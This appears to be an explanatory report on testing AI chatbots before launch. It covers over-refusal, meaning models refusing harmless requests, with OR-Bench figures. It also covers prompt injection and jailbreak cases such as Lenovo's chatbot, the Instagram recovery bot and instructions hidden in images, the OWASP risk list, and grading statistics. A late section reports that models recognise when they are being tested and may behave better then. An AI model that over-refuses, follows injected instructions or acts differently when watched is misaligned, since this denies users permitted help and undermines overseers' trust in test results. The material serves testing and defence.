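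Continuing a passage from the web is also a different task from answering a customer. None of the four benchmarks would show whether a chatbot swears on request after an update or becomes cruder over a long conversation. Through manual checks, the Apertus team found some problems of this kind that its benchmarks had missed. Users of version 1.0 had mostly complained that the model broke down in long conversations, especially when they switched languages, and the team had no benchmark for that. The team has since added an automatic measure of repetitive text.

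### Language, culture and audience

Meta offered BlenderBot 3 only in the United States. Meyer points out that this spared the company trouble in countries such as Germany, which takes Holocaust denial much more seriously. He also worries that training later versions only on American conversations would give them an American idea of what is acceptable.

In an earlier NBC test, testers asked a toy whether Taiwan was a country, and it lowered its voice and insisted that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China. Santa Clara University's *Bunnies that switch voices, sunflowers that claim to be cacti* discusses the case. Many parents in Taiwan or the United States would object to that answer, and the authorities in Beijing would object to the opposite one. A maker that sells the same toy everywhere has to choose one answer, vary it by country, or prevent the toy from discussing the subject.

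Translating an English test set into other languages is not enough, because the translation may lose insults that depend on puns and will not include local slurs that have no English equivalent. Some of the toys in NBC's 2026 test switched from English to Mandarin without warning, so a maker may need to test languages it never meant to offer.

Google notes that the diversity of the people who label the replies can also affect the results, and suggests written guidelines. Guidelines help with borderline cases but cannot supply missing knowledge. If a reply contains a slur against Roma and only one of five labellers recognises the word, a majority vote would pass the reply. A team can avoid this by sending every split vote to someone who knows the language and the group concerned, though that takes longer and such people may be hard to find.

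### The cost of caution

The second point in the bulleted summary that opens Google's guide is "I'm sorry, but I can't help you with this." Google does not explain the line, which looks like a model's refusal to summarise a page about harmful output.

Xu and colleagues measured this kind of over-refusal with the hard subset of OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that look harmful but are mostly harmless. They tested the two models at several points in training. After learning from example conversations, the smaller model refused 3.6 per cent of the requests and the larger one 2.9 per cent. By the end of alignment, the later training meant to make a model helpful and safe, these rates had risen to 81.5 and 67.6 per cent. Most of the increase came when the models learned which of two replies to prefer.

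Some of the requests deserve a refusal, so Xu and colleagues present the figures as a trend, not as the true rate of over-refusal. If 30 per cent of the requests did, the smaller model would have wrongly refused at least 51.5 of every 100 requests, or nearly three-quarters of the harmless ones. But the model at the starting point, which refused only 3.6 requests in 100, would have answered at least 26 that it should have refused. Part of the increase in refusals was therefore probably an improvement, though the team's manual tests also found the finished models too cautious.

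The extra refusals gave little protection against determined users. The smaller model still complied with nearly a third of the HarmBench requests that used jailbreaks. It seems to have learned to refuse requests that look dangerous, and a jailbreak can make a dangerous request look harmless. Xu and colleagues say that how to reduce the models' caution without weakening their safety remains unsolved.

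Over-refusal can also be offensive. If a woman tells a shop's chatbot that a driver called her a slur and asks how to complain, a filter that checks only for slurs may end the conversation. A test set needs to include messages like hers alongside hostile ones and count refusals of such messages as failures. The acceptable number of refusals depends on the audience. A plush cat for three-year-olds can refuse to talk about war with little harm, but a homework app that does the same is of little use to a teenager studying the Second World War.

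## Testing for security vulnerabilities

Security failures are easier to judge than offensive output, though not always easier to find. People may disagree about whether a reply is offensive, but few would argue that a stranger should be able to read a customer's messages. Some security failures come from familiar flaws in the software around the model, such as outdated components, weak passwords, unchecked input and exposed databases. Others, such as prompt injection, are new and come from the way a model processes text.

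### Old flaws around the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that discussions of AI security often overlook long-standing software flaws that are not specific to AI, such as outdated components, poor error handling, passwords left in program code and weak encryption.

Microsoft's red team tested a video-processing product that used an old version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, with a flaw known as server-side request forgery. This flaw lets an outsider make a company's server send requests on their behalf, and the server can often reach internal systems that are closed to the public. An attacker who uploaded a malicious video file could have reached internal resources and gained greater privileges. The product team removed the flaw by updating FFmpeg. They also moved FFmpeg to an isolated environment with no network access, which should limit the damage if somebody finds another flaw.

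Some old kinds of security flaw take a new form in AI products. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research showing that an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot using the lengths of their tokens. The only remedy was to transmit the replies more securely, because the flaw was not in the model.

In June 2025 security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire, a recruitment site used by 90 per cent of McDonald's franchisees. Applicants chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai, which collects their contact details and the shifts they can work. *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, the researchers' account on ian.sh, describes a review that took a few hours. They tried to manipulate Olivia by typing instructions to it but failed, apparently because the bot could give only pre-set responses. They then logged in to the administration pages with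 123456 as both username and password, and found that the software did not check whether the person requesting an applicant's record had permission to see it.

Carroll and Curry reported both flaws on 30 June. The password stopped working within two hours, and Paradox.ai confirmed the following evening that it had fixed everything. Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) explains that the password belonged to a test account that nobody had used since 2019 and that the company should have closed.

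Carroll and Curry say they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. Paradox replies that the researchers viewed the details of only five candidates, and that most of the chat records contained no personal information. The figures differ because the first covers everything an intruder could have reached, while the second covers only what the researchers viewed. The 64 million may also count records rather than people, since it roughly matches the serial number of the researchers' own test application.

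Paradox admits that none of its earlier penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system, had found the missing permission check. Standard security tests can evidently miss ordinary flaws too. The company promised to start paying researchers who report flaws, and called the incident isolated. Krebs on Security (2025) disputes this, citing recent breaches involving Paradox employees in Vietnam.

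Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to try simple techniques first because real attackers do, quoting the security saying "real hackers don't break in, they log in". Their evidence includes a study of fraudulent web pages that had evaded an AI filter. The people who made the pages had mostly used tricks such as cropping an image or stretching a logo, rather than the mathematical attacks common in the research literature.

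### How prompt injection works

A well-written conventional program keeps its instructions apart from the data it processes. If a customer enters "delete all orders" as her name, the program simply stores that text as a name. A language model, however, receives the system prompt, the user's question and any retrieved pages as one sequence of tokens. Because it has learned to follow instructions, it may follow one that appears in a page it was only supposed to summarise.

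An attacker can plant an instruction in an email, a web page or a shared document, which the product passes to the model along with the user's request. If the model follows the instruction, the product may display something false, reveal private data or take an action the user didn't request. The user may have done nothing unusual and may never notice.

The possible damage depends mostly on what the product can read and do. GOV.UK Chat answers from published government pages, so an attacker would first have to get an instruction onto one of them. Those pages also contain no private records to leak. The email assistant in Microsoft's example is much riskier because it can read the user's private messages. If it can only display a summary, the scammer still needs the user to click on the link. If it can also send email, it could pass private messages to the scammer without the user's help.

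Makers' two main defences are to filter outside text before the model reads it and to train the model to give the maker's instructions priority over anything it finds in a document. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend both but conclude that such measures can only reduce the risk. They tell developers to assume that a model may produce any output when given untrusted text and may reveal any private information it is given.

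Microsoft's team is pessimistic partly because of a theoretical result. If a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will draw it out. A model picks each token at random from weighted candidates, all with a probability above zero, so training can make a harmful reply very unlikely but cannot rule it out. The result does not show that an attacker could find the prompt cheaply. The team therefore aims to make an attack cost more than it is worth, which for Microsoft's Phi-3 models meant repeated rounds of attack and repair.

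Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection eventually to resemble the buffer overflow, a memory flaw that was common in software in the early 2000s and that developers have since largely brought under control. This may be too optimistic, because a programmer can fix a buffer overflow by correcting the line of code that causes it, and a model has no such line to correct.

If a model sometimes follows an attacker's instructions, a launch test has to examine the consequences as well as how often this happens. Testers can assume that an attack has succeeded and check what the surrounding software lets the model do. For example, an email assistant might need the user's approval before it writes to a new address. This rule still applies when the model has been fooled, but users who have to approve every message may soon stop reading what they approve.

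### Instructions hidden in images

Attackers can also use images to target products that accept them. The Microsoft red team tested a model that reads text and images, and found that it usually refused harmful requests made in text but often complied when the same kind of request appeared in an image. This was a jailbreak, because the user supplied the image, but the same weakness could matter when a product reads an image from someone else.

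Xu and colleagues report that, before releasing version 1.5, the Apertus project manually tested whether release candidates would follow instructions written inside images, including white text on a white background, which a person would not see. Others had reported that this trick worked against widely used commercial models. The Apertus team did not observe the release candidates following any of the embedded instructions.

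The result is modestly good news for anyone building on Apertus. Xu and colleagues do not state how many images they used or how often they repeated each attempt. The project's manual checks include no equivalent test for sound, which version 1.5 also accepts. The test also covered only the model, not a product with access to customers' inboxes, where a single failure could do far more harm.

### Where old and new flaws meet

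*Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025), a report by the news site Cybernews, describes a cross-site scripting flaw in Lena, Lenovo's customer-service chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Cross-site scripting is a well-known flaw in which a website displays a stranger's text without removing the code in it, and the reader's browser runs that code. In Lena's case, the chatbot wrote the code because a user had asked it to.

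Lenovo's support staff were the most exposed. When an employee opened the conversation, the code could steal the session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps a person logged in. An attacker could have used it to enter the support system as that employee, without a password, and perhaps to read other customers' chats. Cybernews also warned that an intruder might install hidden software or reach other systems on the network, but this is speculation because its researchers did not attempt it.

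Lenovo thanked the researchers and, in a statement printed in Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025), said it had "implemented corrective actions" before customers came to harm. It did not describe the repair, but the usual one is to strip code from the chatbot's replies before any browser displays them, as careful websites do with comments from the public. A user can largely decide what a chatbot writes, so its replies deserve no more trust than the user's own messages. A developer might still skip this step because the text comes from the company's own chatbot.

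The other failure involved High Touch Support, a tool that used AI to help people recover their Instagram accounts. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) tells users that between 17 April and 31 May 2026 a bug may have let an outsider reset their password, enter their account and read their direct messages, contact details and date of birth. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* record 20,225 people affected, while Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a higher number. The official filing is probably the safer source, although its figure comes from Meta.

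Researchers reported the Lenovo and McHire flaws privately, but attackers made this one public. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that instructions for tricking the support bot were circulating on Telegram, and somebody briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian messages. Meta discovered the flaw on 31 May, according to its *Incident Notification* (2026). It switched off the tool, cancelled unused reset links, secured the accounts and fixed the bug.

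Meta denies that the AI tool was to blame. Devitt (2026), in *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts*, quotes a company lawyer's statement that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". By her account, separate code failed to check that the email address in a reset request matched the one on the account. If so, this was a familiar kind of flaw, a missing check like the one that let Carroll and Curry read job applicants' records.

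Willison (2026), a programmer who often writes about AI security, also thinks the case barely counts as prompt injection. He blames Meta for connecting a support bot to the entire account-recovery process. His explanation and Meta's can both be true. A working check would have stopped the intruders regardless of the bot's output, and a bot that could only pass requests to a human would have given them less to exploit. Meta's defence is little help to its customers, who used the tool and the separate code as a single product.

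Testers who judged only the bot's replies could have missed the bug, because a polite and helpful reply was part of the problem. They would probably have found it by asking to recover a test account with the wrong email address and then checking whether the password had changed. Meta's notice to users does not describe what the company tested.

### Attacking a product and attacking with it

Before releasing Apertus 1.5, the project gave the security firm Orange Cyberdefense access to the release candidates. The firm examined whether a criminal could use the model to plan, support or hide attacks on other people's computers, but did not try to break into anything itself.

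Orange Cyberdefense found that Apertus was of limited use to attackers, and much less useful than other common open-weight models. The model also did not reliably produce output in a fixed format, which attackers would need to automate their work. The Apertus safety team saw no reason to block the release.

Comparison with other models is a better argument here than it was for defamation. A hacker can choose among open models and will presumably choose the most useful one, so publishing a weaker one adds little danger. But it doesn't help the builder whose conviction the model invented that other models would have defamed him more often.

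This result is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, Xu and colleagues do not state whether the firm received copies of the models with the refusals removed, which a determined attacker would use. Second, a model that is safe because it is bad at following formats may lose that protection as it improves. The project aims to make its models better at using tools, which depends on much the same skill, so each new version would need a new assessment.

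None of this shows whether a product built on Apertus is secure. A model that is bad at hacking could still follow a hidden instruction and reveal a customer's address, and a secure product could run on a model that is very good at hacking. The two problems also need different fixes. Makers can restrict who may use a model or train it to refuse to help attackers, but to stop a product leaking data they have to change what it can access.

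### The OWASP list

Many security teams start with the lists of common risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. The current list for products built on language models, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), came out on 3 August 2026. Hundreds of security experts contributed to it, and for the first time OWASP compared their ranking with a large body of real incidents.

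SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, lists all ten risks. The last column below is a rough judgement, not OWASP's, of whether a conventional test of passwords, permissions and known software flaws would find each one.

| Rank | Risk | What goes wrong | Found by an ordinary security test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | No |
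| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The product reveals personal or confidential data | Partly; it may miss leaks through the model's replies |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs | Partly; it may miss how the model could misuse them |
| 4 | Supply chain | Someone tampers with an outside model, data set or component | Partly; mainly software components |
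| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data or model to change its output | No |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Excessive use disrupts the service, runs up costs or helps someone copy the model | Mostly, except for copying |
| 7 | Misinformation | A believable falsehood influences a decision | No |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | The product reveals its system prompt or other internal instructions | Mostly not |
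| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search index let someone plant results or infer private data | Mostly not |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | Yes, if testers treat that output as untrusted |

OWASP's definition of prompt injection is broader than most of the examples above suggest. It includes instructions that users type themselves, and even input that changes the model's behaviour by accident. A company that reports having tested for "prompt injection" may therefore have tested only whether users can misdirect the chatbot, not whether instructions hidden in a document can.

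OWASP ranks prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says security teams work hard to stop such attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. This is plausible, and a victim may also never learn that a hidden instruction caused a leak. But the same argument could justify a high rank for almost any rare problem. The failures at McHire and Meta fit the incident record better, since both depended on missing checks in ordinary code.

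The rise of excessive agency from sixth place to third has firmer support. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity backs the project, says in the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) that the experts and the incident data agree most clearly on this risk. Several of the companies praising the list there sell AI security products, so they benefit if the subject seems urgent. But their advice matches that of Microsoft's red team, which is to expect that someone will fool the model and to restrict what it can access. For example, a shop could let its chatbot look up an order but not change the delivery address.

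Ordinary tests miss some items in the table because they examine the wrong material. A scan of program code may find a password in a file but overlook one pasted into the system prompt. OWASP advises developers to assume that users will discover the prompt, to keep secrets out of it, and never to rely on it alone to control who can see what. A scan for outdated software will not show whether someone has tampered with a downloaded model or its training data. Such tampering is especially hard to detect before launch because a poisoned model may behave normally until a user raises a particular subject.

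Many products store documents in a search index as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the documents' meaning, so that the software can find the passages closest to a question. When several companies share one index, an attacker may be able to infer what another company's documents contain even if every login works correctly, so the usual checks can pass despite the leak. A tester could check for this by putting a distinctive made-up fact in one customer's files and looking for traces of it in the answers that other customers receive.

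Misinformation, seventh on OWASP's list, is one of the most common items in its incident data, though many security specialists would find its inclusion odd because it doesn't require a break-in. The definition covers any credible falsehood that influences a person's decision, such as an invented prison sentence for a builder that persuades a neighbour to hire someone else. OWASP recommends basing answers on authoritative, current sources. A company that gives the whole list to its security team should therefore make sure someone on the team knows how to test for false statements about people.

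## Counting failures and setting a pass mark

Testers run their prompts, mark the replies and count the failures, finding, for example, three in 1,000. Whether three is too many depends on what the count implies about the replies the public will get. Even a count of zero doesn't rule out failures after launch.

### No failures in 1,000

Suppose a shop tests its chatbot on 1,000 independent prompts and gets no offensive replies. If the chatbot's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. At any higher rate, more than 95 per cent of such tests would find at least one failure, so the shop can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no more than about 0.3 per cent. For n prompts without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule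 of three.

At a million conversations a day, 0.3 per cent would mean 3,000 offensive replies. The true number may be far lower, but the test cannot show that. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 conversations would pass the same test nine times out of ten and still offend 100 customers a day. The shop would need about 30,000 prompts without a failure to bring the limit down to one in 10,000. If it found three failures in its 1,000 prompts, the limit would rise to about 0.8 per cent.

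The rule assumes that the prompts are independent, but machine-made variations of one prompt, like those in Ofcom's example, are not. If a chatbot answers one version of "Where is my parcel?" politely, it will probably answer the next 200 politely too, so those 200 add little evidence. Ghosh and colleagues call this padding "bulking". One remedy they list is to state how many original prompts and templates a test set contains.

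The prompts also have to resemble what the public will type. This rules out red-team results, because red teamers look for failures and adapt each attempt to the last reply. If 40 of their 200 attempts succeed, the product has weaknesses, but that doesn't mean it will fail for one customer in five. The figure can also be too low, since a team that spends a week on jailbreaks may never ask the innocent question that gets a slur in reply. To turn a red-team result into a public failure rate, the maker would need to know how many users will attack the product and how skilled they are, which it can only guess before launch.

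### The same prompt 50 times

Microsoft's red team ran each prompt 50 times in its gender-bias test, which is enough to detect a strong stereotype. If 40 of the 50 pictures show a male boss, the true share for that prompt probably lies between 67 and 89 per cent. Fifty runs are too few to rule out a rare failure, because a prompt that fails about 6 per cent of the time could still produce 50 clean results.

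Repeating a prompt also reveals little about other prompts. Twenty questions asked 50 times each produce 1,000 replies, but these are weaker evidence than replies to 1,000 different questions. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much weaker:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the total number of replies, m is the number of repeats per question, and ρ measures how alike the results for one question are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 replies are worth about 39 independent ones. With no failures among them, the rule of three would then give a limit of nearly 8 per cent.

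Repeats are most useful when a single question matters in itself, for example whether the product still generates accusations against a man who has already complained. Bullwinkel and colleagues use PyRIT, Microsoft's free red-teaming software, to run enough tests to estimate how likely a given failure is. Labelling every result by hand, as in the bias test, would be impractical at that scale.

### How AILuminate awards its grades

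AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark covering twelve hazards, converts violation rates into grades. MLCommons describes its 12,000 practice prompts as public and its 12,000 official prompts as private, although at launch only a tenth of the practice set was open for anyone to download, and the rest had to be requested. Developers can use the practice set to find problems, and keeping the official set private makes it harder to train a model just to pass. MLCommons also keeps spare prompts that it can swap in to detect models that have learned the official prompts.

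Several evaluator models mark the replies together. MLCommons does not disclose which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts, because a developer could otherwise use the same combination of models as a filter and get a perfect score even if its product was not perfectly safe.

The score is the percentage of replies that break the rules. For every grade except the highest, what matters is the system's score divided by that of a reference system. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that have open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores. At least two such models will therefore always earn Good or better. The page for one of the tested systems, MLCommons' *GPT-4o mini (API)*, gives the resulting boundaries for each hazard in English. These are the ranges for three of them, in percentages of replies that break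 the rules:

| Grade | Rule | Defamation | Hate | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% | 0–0.1 | 0–0.1 | 0–0.1 |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference rate | 0.1–9.0 | 0.1–5.6 | 0.1–8.6 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 9.0–26.9 | 5.6–16.7 | 8.6–25.7 |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference | 26.9–53.7 | 16.7–33.3 | 25.7–51.3 |
| Poor | 3 times the reference or more | 53.7–100 | 33.3–100 | 51.3–100 |

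These boundaries imply that the reference system broke the defamation rule in about 18 per cent of its replies. A system can break it in more than a quarter of its replies and still be rated Good, which a buyer who reads only the rating is unlikely to expect. Ordinary customers would see far fewer violations, because the prompts imitate people who want a smear.

Grades on a relative scale also depend on the reference rate. MLCommons' *SUT 13* shows one anonymous system's results on an unfinished Chinese version of the benchmark, where a system is graded Good on defamation if 16 to 48 per cent of its replies break the rule. For child sexual exploitation, the implied reference rate is about 46 per cent. The formula would grade a system as Fair even if every reply broke the rule, because its failure rate would be only about 2.2 times the reference.

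The Excellent grade has a fixed threshold of 0.1 per cent violating responses, but 1,000 prompts per hazard are too few to show that a system meets it. A system can produce one violation and still qualify. Even if it produces none, its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, by the rule of three at 95 per cent confidence. The overall grade uses all 12,000 prompts, which are enough to test against the threshold.

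### The published grades

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* rates 15 systems tested in English, and none is Excellent. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 MoE are Very Good. Eight systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are Good. Two Mistral models are Fair on their own and Good with a filter on their output. OLMo, an older model that MLCommons included as a control, is Poor.

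Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds Phi 4, graded Very Good, and gives the same grade to Mistral Large with filters, one grade higher than in the MLCommons list. MLCommons may revise results when it finds problems, which could explain the difference. Almost all the models date from 2024, so the grades are little help for choosing a model today. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 109 benchmarked models, but that figure covers MLCommons' whole family of tests, and some of the results are anonymous.

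The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives no results for three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit them. It also warns that a good performance shows only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe.

In a separate draft benchmark, MLCommons adds jailbreaks to the prompts. Stanford HAI reports that nearly every system scored worse under attack, some by a full grade or more. It also reports that most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a set of older benchmarks, so those scores may no longer show meaningful differences between models.

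### China's pass marks

In China, a company has to file a public chatbot with the authorities if it could influence public opinion, and a national standard sets pass marks for the safety assessment. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), in 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year. Its predecessor, the technical document TC260-003 of February 2024, had sections on a keyword list, a bank of test questions, and questions a model should refuse, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

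The current standard has three tests with numerical pass marks:

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 | 1,000 marked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The company must update all three banks at least once a month. The 90 per cent mark is among the standard's main requirements, while the two refusal limits come from an appendix of reference methods.

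The test for safe answers covers 31 risks, including damage to someone's reputation and nine kinds of discrimination. One of the nine is discrimination by occupation, whereas MLCommons allows insults about a person's job. The list also includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image, so a high score partly measures obedience to the state.

With a single pass mark for all 31 risks, a model can do very badly on one of them and still pass. The question bank needs only 20 questions about damage to reputation. A random sample of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 would include about ten of those, and a model that defamed someone in all ten replies would lose one percentage point. AILuminate grades each hazard separately, which would make this failure visible.

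A model can also pass by chance. One that gives safe answers 89 per cent of the time would still reach the 90 per cent pass mark in about one in six random samples of 1,000 answers. If its maker drew five samples and reported only the best, the model would have a 60 per cent chance of passing.

China's approach is better than AILuminate's at catching excessive caution. A chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on AILuminate but fail the Chinese test of questions it should answer. These include questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by blocking every sensitive subject.

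The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China apply the 90 per cent mark to the model's raw output, before any filter, so the finished product may be safer than its score. Prompt injection is not among the 31 risks. Companies have to monitor for it, but assessors check this by reading documents and logs, and there is no pass rate. A note introducing the English translation raises doubts about whether the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese companies are competing hard and releasing models quickly.

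### Who marks the replies

All these percentages depend on a person or program deciding which replies are failures. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that evaluator models work well for simple tasks such as recognising hate speech or explicit sexual content. The models are less reliable in medicine and cybersecurity, and Microsoft has used specialists to assess replies that neither its red team nor a model could.

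MLCommons hired two companies to label sample replies for training AILuminate's evaluators. Three people labelled each reply, and the majority decided. Ghosh and colleagues concede that the labellers needed clearer instructions and that more people should have looked at each reply. They also asked psychiatrists at Stanford to label replies about suicide and self-harm, because an average labeller may miss what is wrong with those replies.

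In a pilot with pictures, none of the automatic evaluators tested accurately reproduced the human judgements. Some open models were also "safe by accident" because they misunderstood dangerous requests instead of refusing them. Improving such a model's understanding might make it less safe.

Judging defamation takes facts more than expertise, and searching records for those facts takes much longer than spotting a slur. Under the AILuminate rules, labellers avoid a similar difficulty with medical, legal and financial advice because they do not assess its accuracy, so a wrong medical answer can pass if it includes a disclaimer.

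Mistakes in marking have a large effect when failures are rare. If v is the true violation rate, a is the share of violations the judge misses, and b is the share of acceptable replies it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

v(1 − a) + (1 − v)b.

Suppose a chatbot breaks the rules in 1 per cent of its replies, and the judge misses 5 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 3 per cent of acceptable replies. The measured violation rate would be 3.9 per cent, and most of the flagged replies would be false alarms.

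MLCommons deliberately accepts many false alarms to miss fewer violations. Ghosh and colleagues consider evaluator error the largest source of uncertainty and warn that the plausible range for a result can span several grades. They expect the effect on grades to be much smaller because the reference system is subject to the same false alarms, but these errors only partly cancel out. If the reference system in this example has a true rate of 5 per cent, the chatbot has a fifth as many violations and deserves Very Good. The judge's errors would raise the measured reference rate to 7.6 per cent and the ratio to just above a half, so the chatbot would get Good.

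Another weakness of the hazard grades is that AILuminate counts any violation against the hazard the prompt was written for. If a defamation prompt produces a reply that defames nobody but helps with fraud, the reply still counts against the system's defamation grade.

### When the policy changes its wording

An evaluator model reads a written policy along with the material it judges. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether the verdict depends on how the policy is phrased. They gave evaluator models records of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) and asked whether each agent had behaved safely. They then reworded the policy, for example by moving the exceptions to the front, and three people had to agree that each new version meant the same as the original.

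Evaluators sometimes give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so Weng and colleagues first gave each one the same prompt three times. Between 0.7 and 6.8 per cent of paired verdicts differed, depending on the model. The researchers subtracted this background rate from the changes they saw after rewording.

For three of the four smaller evaluators, rewording still changed more verdicts than chance would explain, by 3.5 to 7.6 percentage points on average. Moving the exceptions changed an extra 9.1 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts. The paper's abstract gives this as the maximum, but its table shows 10.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash when only the sentence structure changed. The models did respond to the policy. When Weng and colleagues made it more lenient, 32 to 71 per cent of the smaller models' verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe.

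The larger GPT-5.6 Sol changed its verdicts no more often when the policy was reworded than when the same policy was repeated. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", partly because 31 per cent of its changes occurred in clear cases where the policy's meaning had stayed the same. This seems harsh, since they did not subtract the background rate from that figure, and those changes may be ordinary noise. A stronger evaluator may well solve most of the problem, though one model is not much evidence.

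The study covers agents' behaviour, not chatbots' replies. Changed verdicts can also offset each other. If five replies move from safe to unsafe and five move the other way, the violation rate stays the same. But when the researchers added irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes about a review committee, most of the changes were from safe to unsafe. A company that tidies up its policy between two versions of a chatbot could therefore mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product.

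### Models that recognise a test

Anyone relying on a test result also assumes that the model will behave the same way in public, which is doubtful if the model can tell when it is being tested. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that mentions of being evaluated appeared much more often in the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than in that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have recognised more tests than it mentioned, because it writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models.

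Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, found low rates of misbehaviour in its tests but concluded that they were not substantial evidence either way about how well the model was aligned with its makers' intentions. Six days after publishing the model's system card, OpenAI expanded its caution that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. It told readers to weigh the results together with the evidence that the model recognises when it is being evaluated.

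This weakens the rule of three. Suppose a model recognises 800 of 1,000 prompts as tests and behaves unusually well on those. A clean result then reflects its normal behaviour on only 200 prompts, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, or 15,000 failures in a million conversations. In practice the maker cannot make this correction, because it will not know how many prompts the model recognised.

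The problem is probably worse for some harms than for others. A model that recognises a test can easily refuse to write a smear that it might write for a real user. Recognising a test is less likely to prevent a factual error, such as a false claim that a builder went to prison, though it might make the model more likely to express uncertainty. Apollo was testing for misaligned behaviour, so its warning may not apply equally to defamation or rudeness. Recognition has no effect on a missing permission check in the software around the model.

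Realistic prompts should be harder for a model to recognise as a test. AILuminate uses artificial prompts that contractors wrote to fit particular hazards. OpenAI replays past ChatGPT conversations with real users, but a company launching its first chatbot has no such conversations to replay.

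## Who decides whether to release

Even if a company has set a pass mark, someone there still has to look at the failure count and decide whether to release the product as it is, fix it first, release it with restrictions or cancel it. The people who advise on that decision have different concerns and can draw opposite conclusions from the same finding.

### From a finding to a decision

Suppose a search company's testers ask about 200 private individuals, and the release candidate falsely says that three of them have criminal records. The company could accept the risk and launch, delay the launch until a program checks every accusation against the cited pages, launch on time but show no AI summaries for private people's names, or drop the feature.

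To decide whether to release a product, managers need to know how likely a failure is, how much harm it would do, what a repair would cost and what users would lose. One common method is to multiply likelihood by severity and deal with the highest scores first. If someone rates a ruined reputation as 10,000 times worse than a mildly rude reply, one ruined reputation gets the same score as 10,000 such replies. Testing can provide rough estimates of likelihood, but people have to choose the severity ratings.

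In practice, developers may release a product with known flaws, fix it, restrict access or hold it back. The Apertus project released version 1.5 knowing that the model occasionally names another company as its maker in some languages, as Xu and colleagues report. Microsoft's video-processing team replaced the outdated component that the company's red team had found. Meta restricted BlenderBot 3 to the United States, and OpenAI has indefinitely suspended a sexually explicit mode for ChatGPT.

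### What each group asks

A lawyer who reads about the three invented criminal records will ask whether the builder could sue, in which country, what he would have to prove, and what evidence the company could show a court. In Georgia, OpenAI benefited from its warnings and from testimony about its efforts to reduce errors, but the Delaware judge would not credit Google's warnings without evidence of what users had seen. The lawyer will therefore want dated records of the tests, the warnings and any earlier complaints, and will ask who read them.

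Communications staff consider how the public would react to a failure and whether people would still trust the product. They have to ask how easily the failure fits into a screenshot, who would look like the victim, and whether the company could explain it truthfully in a sentence or two. Their priorities can therefore be very different from the lawyer's. DPD's chatbot wrote a rude poem about the company that spread widely but hurt almost nobody else. If a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for a builder, he may lose his livelihood without any journalist hearing of it. A company that ranked failures by likely publicity would fix the chatbot's rudeness before its false claims about people like the builder.

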